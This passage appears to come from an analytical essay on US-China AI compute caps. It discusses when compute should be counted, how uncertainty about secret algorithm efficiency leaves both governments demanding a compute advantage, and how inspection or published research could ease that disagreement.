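The date of the count also matters. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A Chinese government that believed this forecast should want a freeze soon, before its position got worse. But after Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, Tang Jie, who heads the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, replied in June that it "won't take that long", according to Mint. A government that shared his confidence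 would prefer to wait. Astral Codex Ten relays a projection that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed large exports. An American official who expected tighter controls would want to delay the count, while one who expected looser controls would want it early.

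### How secret algorithms make governments cautious

Inspectors can count a rival's chips much more accurately than they can judge its algorithms. Suppose American officials think Chinese and American algorithms are probably about equal, but are 90% sure that the Chinese ones are between a third and three times as efficient as the American ones. The table shows the chance that China would secretly be ahead in effective compute, and repeats the calculation for a tenfold uncertainty in each direction. It assumes the officials' estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

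| US compute as a multiple of China's | Chance China is ahead, threefold uncertainty | Chance China is ahead, tenfold uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 15% | 31% |
| 5 | 1% | 13% |
| 16 | under 0.01% | 2% |

Tenfold may sound like a lot, but it is well below the 61-fold gap between developers in the study of their "secret sauce".

An American government that will accept only a 5% risk of being behind needs at least three times China's compute under the smaller uncertainty and ten times under the larger. A Chinese government that is equally cautious and knows equally little about American laboratories needs the same advantage over the United States. No ratio of compute can satisfy both governments, even if each only wants to avoid falling behind.

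Better information would narrow the disagreement. If inspectors could establish that the two countries' algorithms were within 20% of each other in efficiency, neither side would be more than about two months behind under an equal cap, assuming that efficiency triples every year. If inspectors could only narrow the gap to a factor of three, one side could be a year behind. The Cairo Review argues that believing a rival is ahead could itself be dangerous, because a frightened government might attack the other's data centres.

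To get that information, each country would have to let the other see methods it may want to keep secret. The AI Futures Project thinks publishing all AI research would suit the United States better as part of an international deal than if the country did it alone. It adds that this depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the methods anyway.
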